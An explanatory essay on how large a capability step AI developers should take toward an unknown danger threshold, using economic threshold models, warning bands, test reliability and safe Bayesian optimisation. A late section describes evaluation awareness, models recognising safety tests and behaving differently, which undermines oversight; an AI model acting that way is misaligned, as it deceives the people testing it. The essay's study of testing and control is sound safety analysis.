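# How large a step to take towards an unknown danger threshold in AI scaling

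## What is being chosen when a developer picks the next step?

AI companies train large models in series, each more capable than the one before. When a company has tested its latest model and found nothing catastrophic, it must decide how much more capable to make the next one before testing again. Many researchers fear that at some level of capability a system will acquire a catastrophic property, such as the ability to escape its developer's control, and nobody knows what level that is. The developer therefore makes this decision for each new model without knowing how close it is to the threshold.

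Public argument has mostly been about pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several other American AI firms soon backed him (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). But pace depends on two choices, the size of each advance and the wait between advances. A company that doubles its inputs every three months moves at the same average speed as one that multiplies them by sixteen once a year, but the second company goes through four doublings between checks instead of one.

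### The size of a step

A system's capability level is its position on a single scale of how much it can do. The usual candidate for the scale's unit is effective compute. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model, and effective compute adjusts it for better algorithms, which get more out of the same calculation. A model's effective compute is the training compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute from pretraining, the first stage of training, grows more than tenfold a year.

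Because effective compute grows by multiplying, it is easiest to count the growth in doublings. A fourfold increase is two doublings, and a tenfold increase is a little over three. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the increase in effective compute between the two models at between 100,000 and one million times, or 17 to 20 doublings.

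The danger threshold is the capability level at which a catastrophic property first appears. A step is the increase in capability between one checked system and the next, and the margin is the distance from the current level to the threshold. Overshoot is how far past the threshold the developer has gone by the time it finds out or stops. Suppose a developer is at level 8, meaning eight doublings above some reference system, and the threshold is at 9.5. The margin is then 1.5 doublings. A fourfold step takes the developer to level 10 and overshoots by 0.5 doublings, while a sixteenfold step takes it to level 12 and overshoots by 2.5. If the threshold were at 13, both steps would be harmless, yet the test results at level 8 might be the same. The developer chooses the step without knowing the margin, and learns the overshoot only afterwards, if at all.

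When there are several developers, the frontier is the highest level any of them has reached. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms and assumes that the danger depends only on the frontier, so how far the second firm trails the first doesn't affect the risk. This follows if all developers face the same threshold, because a follower then only reaches levels the leader has already reached.

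### Odds on a threshold nobody has seen

The probability tools come largely from the economics of climate change and natural resources, where planners also raise a quantity (or draw one down) towards an unknown limit. The planners start with a prior, a probability distribution over where the threshold lies. The prior determines the survival probability S(x), which is the chance that the threshold lies beyond a given level x. If the prior is uniform over levels 0 to 20, then S(8) is 12/20, or 60%.

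A developer that reaches level 8 unharmed has learned something. Every location below 8 drops out, and the remaining locations share the whole probability between them. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, describe this rule as a truncation of the prior. It gives the chance that the next step, of size s, crosses the threshold:

1 − S(x + s) / S(x)

The hazard is the same chance per unit of capability, for a very small step. Under the even prior, the hazard at level 8 is 1/12, or about 8% per doubling, and it rises as the untried range shrinks. A constant hazard instead corresponds to an exponential distribution for the threshold, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. If that hazard is 5% per doubling, the chance that a fourfold step crosses the threshold is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, wherever the step starts. There may also be no threshold within reach. In *Tipping Points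 and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) interpret the probability remaining on levels no policy will ever explore as the chance that no tipping point exists.

The following table is an illustration; the priors are invented.

| Prior over the threshold | Chance it lies beyond level 8 | Chance that a fourfold step from 8 crosses it | Chance that a fourfold step from 14 crosses it |
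|---|---|---|---|
| Even over levels 0 to 20 | 60% | 17% | 33% |
| Constant hazard of 5% per doubling | 67% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Even odds that no threshold exists; otherwise a constant hazard of 10% per doubling | 72% | 5.6% | 3.6% |

Depending on the prior, the risk of taking the same size of step doubles, stays the same or falls by a third as a developer with a clean record moves from level 8 to level 14. A clean record up to level 14 is weak evidence about which prior is right, favouring the last over the first by only about two to one. Lemoine and Traeger treat this as a deeper kind of uncertainty than ordinary risk, because there are no records of recently crossed thresholds from which to estimate the odds. AI lacks such records too, which weakens any single figure for the danger of the next step.

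Hazard can also accumulate over time. In an example from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Gan distinguishes step hazard, which accrues per unit of capability gained because each stronger system has unknown properties, from state hazard, which accrues with every month that a system of a given capability is in use. The type of hazard determines what stopping achieves. In *Racing to Ruin* all the danger is step hazard, so a firm that stops adds no more of it, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a system whose capability has outpaced safety stays dangerous throughout a pause.

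### One decision or many

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) presents an older model of shared danger, one without steps. Each of N agents can undertake an initiative that affects everybody, such as spraying sulfates to cool the planet. All of them want the common good, and none is biased. Each estimates the initiative's true value V* with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. One actor is enough, so the outcome depends on the group's highest estimate, not its average. If V* is negative and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a lone agent wrongly acts with probability 1 − F(−V*), and at least one of N agents does so with probability 1 − F(−V*)^N. With errors from a standard normal distribution and a true value of −1, that is 16% for one agent and about 50% for four. Bostrom and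 colleagues named this effect the unilateralist's curse. An agent who understands the problem should demand more than a positive estimate before acting. If the true value itself comes from a standard normal distribution, the best cut-off is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four.

Each of those agents makes a single yes-or-no decision. Some models of AI competition have the same form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, treats the race between countries as a single round with a binary choice, and lists both features among its limitations. A developer that chooses steps is in a rather different position.

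A developer's mistakes can vary in size. In the 2016 model, an agent who misjudges the initiative simply acts, whereas a developer that misjudges the margin may overshoot the threshold by half a doubling or by four doublings. The difference could matter a good deal if the developer can still contain a system after a small overshoot.

The developer also learns between choices, but only by scaling beyond the highest level it has reached. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) describes a decision-maker who draws down a reserve with a tipping point at some unknown lower level. While the reserve stays above its historic minimum, there is no risk of tipping and nothing to learn about where the tipping point lies. Both the risk and the learning resume when the reserve reaches a new minimum. The developer faces the same problem, except that its threshold lies above the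 levels already reached. Training another model at an old level carries no risk of crossing the threshold and gives no information about where it is, so the developer cannot get that information without taking the risk.

Then there is accumulation. Twenty steps that each carry a 1% risk leave an 18% chance of catastrophe somewhere along the way, so "only one per cent" is a poor defence of a step unless the developer also says how many more it intends to take. (Whether cutting a fixed distance into more steps lowers the total is another matter, and depends on what the developer can see on the way.)

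In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, firms advance at a fixed speed and decide only when to stop for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can choose any speed between zero and full and change it at any time, which is closer to the real decision. But neither model has firms advance by a set amount, test what they have built, and then choose the next amount.

### Simplifications

The vocabulary so far depends on four assumptions: there is one scale, there is one threshold, the threshold doesn't move, and crossing it is immediately apparent. All four may be false.

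A single scale hides differences between abilities, since a model can be strong at programming and weak at biology. Effective compute is an inconsistent measure even of general ability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured gain from better algorithms depends on how much compute the model uses and which older method they are compared with. The move from an older network design to the transformer and a rebalancing of model size against training data account for 88% of the total gains the paper extrapolates, and the benefit of both grows with scale. Published estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms run from threefold to sixtyfold, or 1.6 to 5.9 doublings, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Two competent observers could therefore disagree by four doublings about how far a developer moved last year through algorithms alone. *A Rosetta Stone for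 AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates capability directly, then tracks how much less training compute a given capability takes over time, or how much more capability a given amount of compute produces.

There may also be several thresholds, so a developer could have a wide margin on one danger and none on another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the safety plan of Google DeepMind researchers, separates misuse by people from misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. For misuse, it proposes capability thresholds, each tied to a score on tests of dangerous capabilities.

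The threshold can move, and safety research aims to raise it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that the safe level of capability rises at a constant rate whatever the firms do, so waiting widens the margin. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gets a similar effect by letting safety knowledge scale down both step hazard and state hazard. In Gan's illustrative calibration, one year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the hazard at every later level to 36% of what it would have been, though this figure is fitted to a scenario, not to data. The threshold could also come closer, for instance if users found ways to get more out of a model already in service.

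Liski and Salanié challenge the assumption that a crossing shows at once. In the usual threshold models, a planner who has seen no catastrophe is certain that no past step triggered one, and they think this fits most real situations badly. Their analogy is a skater on thin ice, where the first crack is the trigger and the ice breaks some time later. If AI works like that, the developer at level 8 may already be past the threshold even though nothing has happened yet.

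### A cliff and a slope

Even with all four simplifications granted, the right size of step depends on what the ground looks like just before the threshold.

The danger threshold could be a cliff. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models this possibility with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump when some controlling quantity passes a critical value. In the model, an AI system stays in a safe state with zero loss until the quantity passes that value, then jumps to a distant state with a large loss. Because the loss is zero both just below the critical value and ten doublings below it, a developer who watches only losses can't tell how close the system is to the jump. Perrier recommends monitoring the controlling quantity and keeping it clear of the critical value, but this is of limited use to a developer that doesn't know the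 critical value. Perrier also leaves open whether the quantity is compute, data, the strength of attacks on the system or something else. The paper is a short piece of theory without measurements, so it shows only that a cliff is a coherent possibility.

Alternatively, the danger may rise gradually enough for the developer to measure it while scaling. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities grow in calendar time. If they are right, a developer can test at each scale, catch mistaken assumptions as they surface, and prepare for the next few scales rather than for every possible future system. Their evidence is that AI progress has not looked discontinuous so far, but that evidence comes from levels that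 developers have already passed.

Both pictures can be true of the same system, because capability can grow continuously even if harm has a cliff. A model's skill at breaking out of a secured computer might improve steadily from one version to the next but do no damage until a version is just good enough to succeed. The developer would see steady improvement in tests of that skill, but would have no actual break-outs on record until then.

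## If nothing is visible before the edge, does step size matter?

Suppose the danger threshold is a cliff and no test gives any sign of it in advance, so the developer learns after each step only whether it has crossed. Taking smaller steps then doesn't reduce the chance of crossing, which depends on where the developer starts and where it finally stops, not on how many steps it takes in between.

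### Why splitting the distance changes nothing

S(x) is the chance that the threshold lies beyond level x. A developer unharmed at level x₀ therefore survives a step to x₁ with probability S(x₁)/S(x₀) and, if it does, survives the next step to x₂ with probability S(x₂)/S(x₁). The chance of surviving both is the product of the two, in which S(x₁) cancels:

S(x₁)/S(x₀) × S(x₂)/S(x₁) = S(x₂)/S(x₀)

The right-hand side is the chance of surviving a single step from x₀ to x₂. The intermediate levels cancel in the same way for any number of steps.

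Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 doublings, and a developer who is unharmed at level 2 plans to reach level 5. The threshold must lie somewhere in the remaining 8 doublings, so a single step of 3 crosses it with probability 3/8. If the developer instead takes three steps of 1, the probability of crossing is 1/8 on the first step, 1/7 on the second and 1/6 on the third, because each safe step leaves fewer places where the threshold could be. The chance that all three steps are safe is 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 5/8, so the total chance of crossing is again 3/8.

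A developer that goes from level 2 to level 5 in small steps could still stop at 3 or 4, but it will have no new reason to. On reaching level 3 unharmed, it learns only that the threshold is not below 3, and at level 2 it could already work out what it would believe in that case. Diekert (2015), in *Threatening Thresholds*, a study of natural resources that collapse under too much use, describes such learning as "only affirmative". If 5 was the right target at level 2, it is still the right target at 3 and 4. Small steps also don't correct a target that was wrong from the start.

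### How far to go

The decision that matters is therefore where to stop. Continuing the illustration, let the benefit be proportional to the level the developer reaches, and let the payoff be zero if it crosses the threshold. A developer unharmed at level x that aims for a higher level y can expect a payoff of

y × (10 − y) / (10 − x)

The starting level x only scales this expression, so the best target from any level below 5 is y = 5, where y(10 − y) is largest. From level 2, the best step is 3, which has a 3/8 chance of crossing the threshold but still raises the expected payoff from 2 to about 3.1. From level 4, the best step is 1, which has a 1/6 chance of crossing and raises the expected payoff only from 4 to about 4.2. From level 5, no step is worth taking, since a step to 6 would cut the expected payoff to 4.8. A developer that has reached level 7 unharmed should stay there because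 it now knows that level is safe, even though going there was a bad bet.

Giving a catastrophe a payoff of zero is generous, because it treats the catastrophe as no worse than having no AI at all. If crossing the threshold instead costs C, in the same units as the benefit, the best target falls to 5 − C/2. With C at 4, the developer should stop at level 3, and with C at 10, it should stay at level 0. The best stopping point therefore depends as much on how bad the catastrophe is as on where the threshold might be.

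The general rule comes from comparing gain and loss over a very small advance. The advance adds a little to the benefit b, at the rate b′ per doubling. It also puts everything the developer already has at risk, at the hazard h per doubling. With the payoff after a crossing back at zero, the two balance when

b′(x) / b(x) = h(x)

The left-hand side is the proportional gain from more capability. The developer should continue while this gain exceeds the hazard and stop when the two are equal. In the illustration, the proportional gain at level x is 1/x and the hazard is 1/(10 − x), which are equal at x = 5.

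### Priors under which nobody stops

Whether the hazard ever becomes high enough to justify stopping depends on the shape of the prior. The next table illustrates this by applying the stopping rule to the three invented priors from the previous section, again with the benefit proportional to the level.

| Prior over the threshold | Level at which to stop | Best step from 8 | Best step from 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
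| Even over levels 0 to 20 | 10 | 2 | None |
| Constant hazard of 5% per doubling | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Even odds that no threshold exists; otherwise a constant hazard of 10% per doubling | Never | No limit | No limit |

Under the third prior, each safe doubling makes it more likely that there is no threshold. The hazard falls faster than the proportional gain, and the two never meet. If the developer gives more than about a 12% chance to there being no threshold, and the hazard is otherwise constant, the stopping condition never holds, however large that constant hazard is. This result assumes that the benefit grows without limit and that a catastrophe destroys no more than the benefit already gained.

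How the benefit grows also matters. If each doubling increases the benefit by 8% and carries a constant 5% hazard, the developer never has a reason to stop, and if the two figures are swapped, it never has a reason to start.

This result makes it hard to get a safe stopping point from a formula. At level 14, one of these developers should have stopped four doublings ago, another should continue for six more, and the third should never stop. Yet a clean record up to level 14 does little to help us choose between their priors.

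Climate economists face the same difficulty. *The Economics of Tipping Points*, a review by Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), compares two ways of learning from the fact that nothing has happened yet. In one, the threshold lies somewhere below a known upper limit, so each safe degree of warming makes the next one more dangerous, and the best carbon tax grows faster than the economy. In the other, due to Gerlagh and Liski, the hazard is either zero or some fixed positive rate, and each year without tipping makes zero more likely. If the two possibilities start out equally likely and the positive rate is 5% a year, twenty such years reduce the probability of the positive rate to about 26%. The best tax in this model grows more slowly than the economy. Whether the same uneventful record calls for more caution or less therefore depends on the model.

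### One step at most

The illustration leaves out time. With no discounting, one step and three steps are equally good. Diekert's model adds impatience, which makes the single step better.

In the model's simplest form, a single planner chooses in each period how much of a resource to use. The resource renews itself fully every period unless use exceeds a threshold, in which case it collapses for good. The threshold never moves. The planner doesn't know where it is but has a prior over it, and knows that the highest level of use so far is safe. More use brings more benefit, though possibly at a diminishing rate, and later benefits count for less. It makes no difference how far past the threshold the planner goes. Diekert also rules out early warning signals: the state of the resource at a safe level gives no hint of how near the threshold is. (Much of the paper is about several users sharing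 the resource, which bears on competition between developers.)

Let u be the benefit per period and β the discount factor, the weight on next period's benefit relative to this one's. If the planner at safe level x takes one step of size s and then stays put, the expected value is

u(x + s) + [β / (1 − β)] × [S(x + s) / S(x)] × u(x + s)

The first term is the benefit in the period of the step, which the planner gets even if the resource then collapses. The second is the benefit in all later periods, weighted by the chance that the step was safe.

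Diekert proves that the best plan contains at most one step. A plan to take two steps carries the same total risk as covering the whole distance at once, by the cancellation above. Taking the second step later postpones both its danger and its gain. But the planner would take it later only if the gain then outweighed the danger. Judged from the start, the chance that the threshold lies in the second stretch is smaller, because it might lie in the first stretch instead. A second step that is worth taking later is therefore worth taking now. The planner either stays at the present level for ever, or advances once and, if the resource survives, stays at the new level for ever.

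The best single step shrinks as the safe level rises, because a planner at a higher safe level has less to gain from advancing and more to lose. This happens even when the danger per doubling is constant. In the illustration with a constant hazard of 5%, the best step falls from 12 at level 8 to 6 at level 14. Diekert works out a case with an even prior and a benefit equal to the square root of the level. Scaled to a range of 10 doublings, and with the paper's discount factor of 0.8, the best step is 4.2 from level 0 and 2 from level 2, and it falls to zero at about level 3.8. Diminishing returns make this planner stop earlier than the one whose best level was 5.

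Two of the paper's extensions matter for AI. The first allows the collapse to come some time after the crossing, as in Liski and Salanié's analogy of a skater on ice. Diekert argues that a single step is still best because the planner learns nothing before the collapse arrives, although the size of that step will generally change.

The other extension limits how much of the resource is available and lets that limit grow over time. The planner may then advance for several periods in a row, going as far as the limit allows each time, until it reaches a level where it prefers to stop. An AI developer is in much the same position, since it can only train as large a model as its chips and money permit. So a history of gradual scaling is not in itself evidence of caution, because a developer that would have taken the whole distance in one step if it could would have the same history.

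### Does stopping end the danger?

In all these examples, a developer is safe for as long as it stays where it is. In a hazard-rate model, by contrast, catastrophe can happen in any period with some probability, even if nothing changes. When the hazard is a constant h, the average wait for the catastrophe is 1/h, as Li and colleagues set out. Gan's example of 1% a month, which came to 11% over a year, therefore means an average wait of 100 months and a 70% chance of catastrophe within ten years. Unless the hazard fades, the chance of survival falls towards zero.

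Economic work on these problems covered both kinds of danger from the start. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces society's consumption to zero. Its two cases are a temporary catastrophe, such as radioactive pollution from a nuclear power plant, and an irreversible one, such as using up a resource that has no substitute without realising how little was left. Li and colleagues place the nuclear case among the models in which no level is ever completely safe, because a plant that ran without accident last year may have one this year if conditions are worse.

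Twenty years later, Tsur and Zemel worked with a fixed threshold in an unknown place. As Li and colleagues describe this model, a planner draws down a stock, and any level the stock has already reached without disaster is safe to return to. Over a range of stock levels, the best policy is to keep the stock where it is, because drawing it down further would risk more than it gained and building it up would give up income without making anything safer. The developer at level 7 is in the same position.

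The two kinds of model can lead to opposite recommendations. If the hazard is constant and the planner can't affect it, as with an asteroid strike, Li and colleagues explain that the planner should generally use more of the resource now, because the future is less likely to arrive. If the hazard depends on what the planner does, the planner should usually show restraint, though this can depend on how willing the planner is to shift consumption over time.

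Diekert prefers the threshold model, and objects that a hazard-rate model makes disaster inevitable even if people stop polluting altogether. Diekert concedes that, near a threshold, random shocks could cause a crossing even if people go no further. But the paper also cites Lemoine and Traeger's argument that this apparent randomness may only reflect ignorance of exactly what triggers a crossing. On their view, a fuller model would replace the randomness with uncertainty about the trigger.

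For AI, the answer probably depends on how the system is used. If a model sits unused on a developer's servers, its danger should stay roughly where it was when the tests ended, and the threshold model fits well. Once the model is in wide use, new users, tools and attempts at misuse appear every month, so a clean record at the same capability level is a weaker guarantee. In the previous section's terms, the threshold model contains only step hazard, and a hazard-rate model adds state hazard. If most of the danger is state hazard, stopping at the right level is not enough, and the developer also has to consider withdrawing the system or making it safer.

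### A climate simulation

Lemoine and Traeger put an unknown threshold into DICE, a standard computer model of the world economy and the climate. A single policymaker decides how much to consume, invest and spend on cutting emissions. Temperatures the world has already reached are safe, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest of these and 4.27°C above the 1900 level. The chance of crossing it in a given year follows the same rule as for the developer's steps.

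Crossing the threshold permanently changes the climate, and the policymaker then chooses the best policy for the new conditions. In one set of runs, temperature becomes more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Doubling carbon dioxide normally causes 3°C of warming in DICE, but after the crossing it causes 4, 5 or 6°C. In the other set, oceans and forests remove carbon dioxide from the air more slowly.

Without any threshold, the best policy lets warming peak at 3.3°C. The strongest version of the sensitivity change lowers the peak to 2.8°C, and the weakest to 3.0°C. The published version, *Watch your step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), likewise reports that the possibility of tipping lowers peak warming under the best policy by up to 0.5°C. These figures are for paths on which the world happens never to cross the threshold.

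The policymaker accepts a large risk. The simulation starts at about 0.7°C of warming, so under the model's prior a path that peaks at 2.8°C has a nearly 60% chance of crossing the threshold, compared with about 73% for a peak of 3.3°C. This risk can be the best policy because a crossing in this model makes the climate worse but leaves an economy that can adapt. The half-degree difference between these peaks is therefore no guide to how far an AI developer should hold back from a catastrophe that leaves nobody to adapt. It also depends heavily on the prior. If the highest possible threshold is 3°C, the best peak falls to just above 2.5°C under the strongest changes, and as the upper limit rises towards 9°C, the best policy approaches the one with no threshold.

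The simulation also suggests that delayed effects make it harder to stop at the edge of the safe region. Lemoine and Traeger ran a version in which temperature responds to carbon dioxide at once. The policymaker then lets the temperature rise to a certain level and holds it there for most of a century, because further warming would risk crossing the threshold and staying at that level would not. In the full model, warming lags behind emissions and this plateau disappears. Temperature peaks only when the concentration of carbon dioxide is already falling, and past emissions can carry the world over the threshold even after the concentration has stabilised. A developer faces a similar lag if its systems keep gaining capability after it decides to stop, for instance because engineers build better tools around a finished model. It would then have to stop scaling before its systems reach the level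 of capability at which it wants to end up.

### When small steps would help

The case against small steps assumes that every crossing is equally bad. This assumption can fail in *A class of singular control problems with tipping points*, the recent model of a decision-maker drawing down a reserve. The reserve also fluctuates by chance, and the best policy when it is at a record low takes one of several forms. The decision-maker should sometimes let the reserve recover and draw only on the surplus, and sometimes take a large amount at once and then wait, much as Diekert's planner would.

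But in some cases no best policy exists. The decision-maker would like to draw the reserve down to some target at once if that wouldn't cross the tipping point, but it can't know this beforehand. A jump past the tipping point could leave too little in reserve for the poorer conditions that follow. The decision-maker can get as close as it likes to the ideal by drawing the reserve down continuously and very fast, so that it notices the tipping point almost as soon as it reaches it. This amounts to taking tiny steps with hardly any wait between them, so it supports small steps but not slow progress. It works only if a crossing is visible immediately.

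The developer going from level 2 to level 5 crosses the threshold with probability 3/8 whether it takes one step or three. If it crosses, it overshoots by an average of 1.5 doublings with a single step, but only 0.5 with steps of 1. Smaller steps don't help if any crossing is fatal, but they could decide the outcome if the developer can still contain a small overshoot. Diekert likewise attributes the single step to the fact that overshooting does no extra harm, and contrasts this with a 1991 model by Rob in which overshooting is costly and learning is gradual.

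Warning signs would undermine the argument more directly, because the developer would learn more from each step than that it had survived. If some test result changes one doubling before the threshold, a developer that moves half a doubling at a time will see the change before it crosses, while one that moves three doublings at a time may pass both the sign and the threshold in a single step. Diekert leaves this possibility to future work, and research on safe exploration starts from it.

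Protective work between steps can also lower the total risk, since the cancellation holds only if the odds on the threshold stay fixed while the developer advances. Suppose the developer does safety research after its first step from level 2, and this halves the chance of crossing on each of the two remaining steps. The three chances are then 1/8, 1/14 and 1/12, and the total risk falls from 37.5% to about 26%. But if the developer did the same research before leaving level 2 and then took a single step of 3, it would halve the risk of the whole distance, to about 19%. The research is a reason to take small steps only if it can't be done on the older system because the problems it has to solve don't yet appear there.

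## When do warning signs make smaller steps safer?

Small steps can lower the chance of catastrophe if the developer gets a warning before reaching the danger threshold. The warning band is the range of capability just below the threshold where tests can detect that the threshold is near.

### Landing in the warning band

Suppose the band is w doublings wide and the developer advances d doublings at a time, testing each new system. Assume for now that the tests are perfect, so they give a warning everywhere in the band and nowhere before it, and that the developer stops when they do. The last step before the threshold is between 0 and d doublings short of it. If the threshold lies at random relative to the steps, every distance in that range is equally likely. The developer gets a warning if the distance is w or less, so the chance of a warning is the smaller of 1 and w/d.

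If the band is one doubling wide, for example, a developer that doubles its effective compute at each step always lands in it. A developer that takes fourfold steps (two doublings) misses it half the time, and one that takes sixfold steps (2.6 doublings) misses it 61% of the time.

Without warning signs, the developer going from level 2 to level 5 had a 37.5% chance of crossing the threshold, however it divided the distance. With a band of one doubling, a single step of 3 has a 25% chance of crossing, because tests at level 2 can reveal the threshold only if it is below level 3. Two steps of 1.5 reduce the risk to 12.5%. Three steps of 1 eliminate it, so steps of half a doubling would be no safer.

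In practice nobody knows how wide the band is, and guessing its average width isn't enough. If the width is equally likely to be a quarter of a doubling or one and three-quarters, the average is one doubling, but a developer taking steps of one doubling misses the band 37.5% of the time. Those steps never miss the wide band, but they miss the narrow one 75% of the time. The safety buffers in AI companies' policies depend on a guess of this kind.

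### Repeated tests and shared errors

Real tests also sometimes miss the danger. Suppose each test in the band has a 70% chance of detecting it. A developer that moves a quarter of a doubling at a time fits four tests into a one-doubling band. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, compared with 30% for a single test. By this calculation, even steps much shorter than the band are worth taking.

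But the errors may have a common cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer's testing method cannot detect this danger. If the method can detect it, each test does so with probability 87.5%, so a single test still has a 70% chance of detecting the danger overall. The probability that all four tests miss it is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴, or about 20%, and more tests cannot bring it below 20%.

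The next table gives the chance of reaching the threshold without a warning when the band is one doubling wide. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Step | Perfect tests | 70% tests, independent errors | 70% tests, 20% chance of shared blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold (2.6 doublings) | 61% | 73% | 73% |
| Fourfold (2 doublings) | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Twofold (1 doubling) | 0% | 30% | 30% |
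| 1.4-fold (half a doubling) | 0% | 9% | 21% |
| 1.2-fold (a quarter of a doubling) | 0% | 0.8% | 20% |

Shrinking the steps from fourfold to twofold more than halves the chance of a miss, whether or not the tests share errors. Shrinking them further to quarter-doublings divides that chance by 37 if the errors are independent, but cuts it by only a third if all the tests can miss at once.

One likely shared cause is weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out everything a model can do with better prompts, tools or further training. If a developer's method understates every model by half a doubling, the alarm comes half a doubling late, and half of a one-doubling band is lost. If it understates every model by a whole doubling, the alarm never comes before the threshold, however short the steps. Shah and colleagues point out that someone outside the company may find the missing technique,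 suddenly giving users capabilities that never went through safety testing.

Another shared cause is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently than it would in real use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes written during safety tests that it thought someone was testing it. A developer's tests tend to resemble each other, so a model that can spot one can probably spot the rest. The problem may also get worse as the developer scales up, since a stronger model should be better at telling a test from real use. If the chance of detecting the danger falls from 70% on the first test in the band to 50%, 30% and 10% on the next three, all four tests miss it 9% of the time, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

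The developer would do better to spread its four tests over methods with different weaknesses. If it uses two methods, each with an independent 20% chance of blindness, and runs each twice, the chance that all four tests miss falls from 20% to 4.5%. Similarly, Shah and colleagues recommend having a separate in-house team or outside partners attack the safeguards against misuse, so that the testers don't share the builders' blind spots.

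Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer going through ten safe doublings has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm with one test per doubling, and an 87% chance with four. If the developer gets used to dismissing alarms, the extra tests could leave it worse off.

### How far a measured score lets a developer go

So far each test has given only a yes or a no. If a test gives a score, the developer can also see how far that score is from a limit. Safe exploration methods, studied in machine learning and robotics, use such scores to decide how far it is safe to go next. One of the best known is SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) adapts SafeOpt to robot tuning, where an engineer wants to find the best settings without ever trying one that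 makes the robot crash.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sets out the problem formally. A function f gives the safety score of every input x, and an input is safe if f(x) is at least h. The engineer doesn't know f, but starts with at least one input known to be safe and with a number L that limits how fast the score can change between inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. L is the steepest slope the function can have.

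SafeOpt then works in a loop, which *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) describes step by step. A statistical model fitted to the measurements so far gives each input a predicted score and an uncertainty. From these the algorithm computes a range of plausible scores, and it keeps only the part that overlaps with the earlier range, so the range can narrow but never widen. The bottom of the range is the lower confidence bound, l(x). The algorithm counts a new input x′ as safe if some input x already in the safe set satisfies

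l(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h

In other words, x′ must be safe even if the true score at x is at the bottom of its range and falls from there as steeply as it can. SafeOpt next tries the input with the most uncertain score among those in the safe set that might be the best or whose measurement might enlarge the set. As measurements accumulate, the lower bounds rise and the safe set expands.

For a developer moving up a single scale of capability, the rule gives the longest safe step:

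(l(x) − h) / L

To find the minimum number of doublings before its safety score reaches the limit, a developer can divide the score's distance above the limit by the most the score can fall per doubling. If the score is at least 0.3 above the limit and can fall by at most 0.1 per doubling, the developer can advance 3 doublings without going below the limit. If the score is only 0.05 above the limit, the developer can advance half a doubling.

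Steps chosen in this way shrink as the developer nears the limit. Suppose the score starts 0.3 above the limit and actually falls by 0.05 per doubling, half the assumed maximum, so the limit is six doublings away. The first step is 3 doublings, half the distance to the limit. The next three are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 doublings, which brings the total to about 5.6. Each later step is also half the one before, so the developer never crosses the limit.

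Measurement error makes the developer stop earlier. If the test is accurate only to within 0.05, the lower bound reaches the limit while the true score is still 0.05 above it, so in this example the developer stops one doubling early. To go further, the developer needs a more precise test. Repeating the test reduces random error but doesn't correct for weak elicitation, which shifts every score in the same direction.

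*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* also extends the algorithm to several safety limits at once, so the tightest limit determines the step size. A developer with room for 3 doublings on cyber-attack tests but only one on biology tests can advance only one doubling. It might do better by improving only the capabilities it wants. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for enlarging the safe set in all directions, including ones already known to be unpromising. A developer that wants a model that is better at programming may likewise be able to train one without moving closer to its biology limit, although measuring capability on a single scale hides that option.

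If its assumptions hold, then with high probability SafeOpt never tries an unsafe input and eventually comes close to the best input it can reach safely. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that the reachable inputs are found by starting with those known to be safe and repeatedly adding every input that must also be safe given the slope limit, until there are none left to add. If a better input lies beyond an unsafe stretch, the algorithm will never get to it.

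### What a sudden drop does to the guarantee

The guarantee fails if the score is discontinuous. If the score drops at a single point from 0.25 above the limit to below it, no finite maximum slope L describes the drop, and the longest step the rule can justify is zero. A developer that assumes a maximum slope of 0.1 anyway will calculate, just before the drop, that it can safely advance 2.5 doublings. Its data won't contradict the assumption, because every measurement so far comes from before the drop, where the score changes smoothly. Perrier's worked example of a cliff also has no finite maximum slope, because beyond the critical value the state of the system changes with the square root of the excess, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero.

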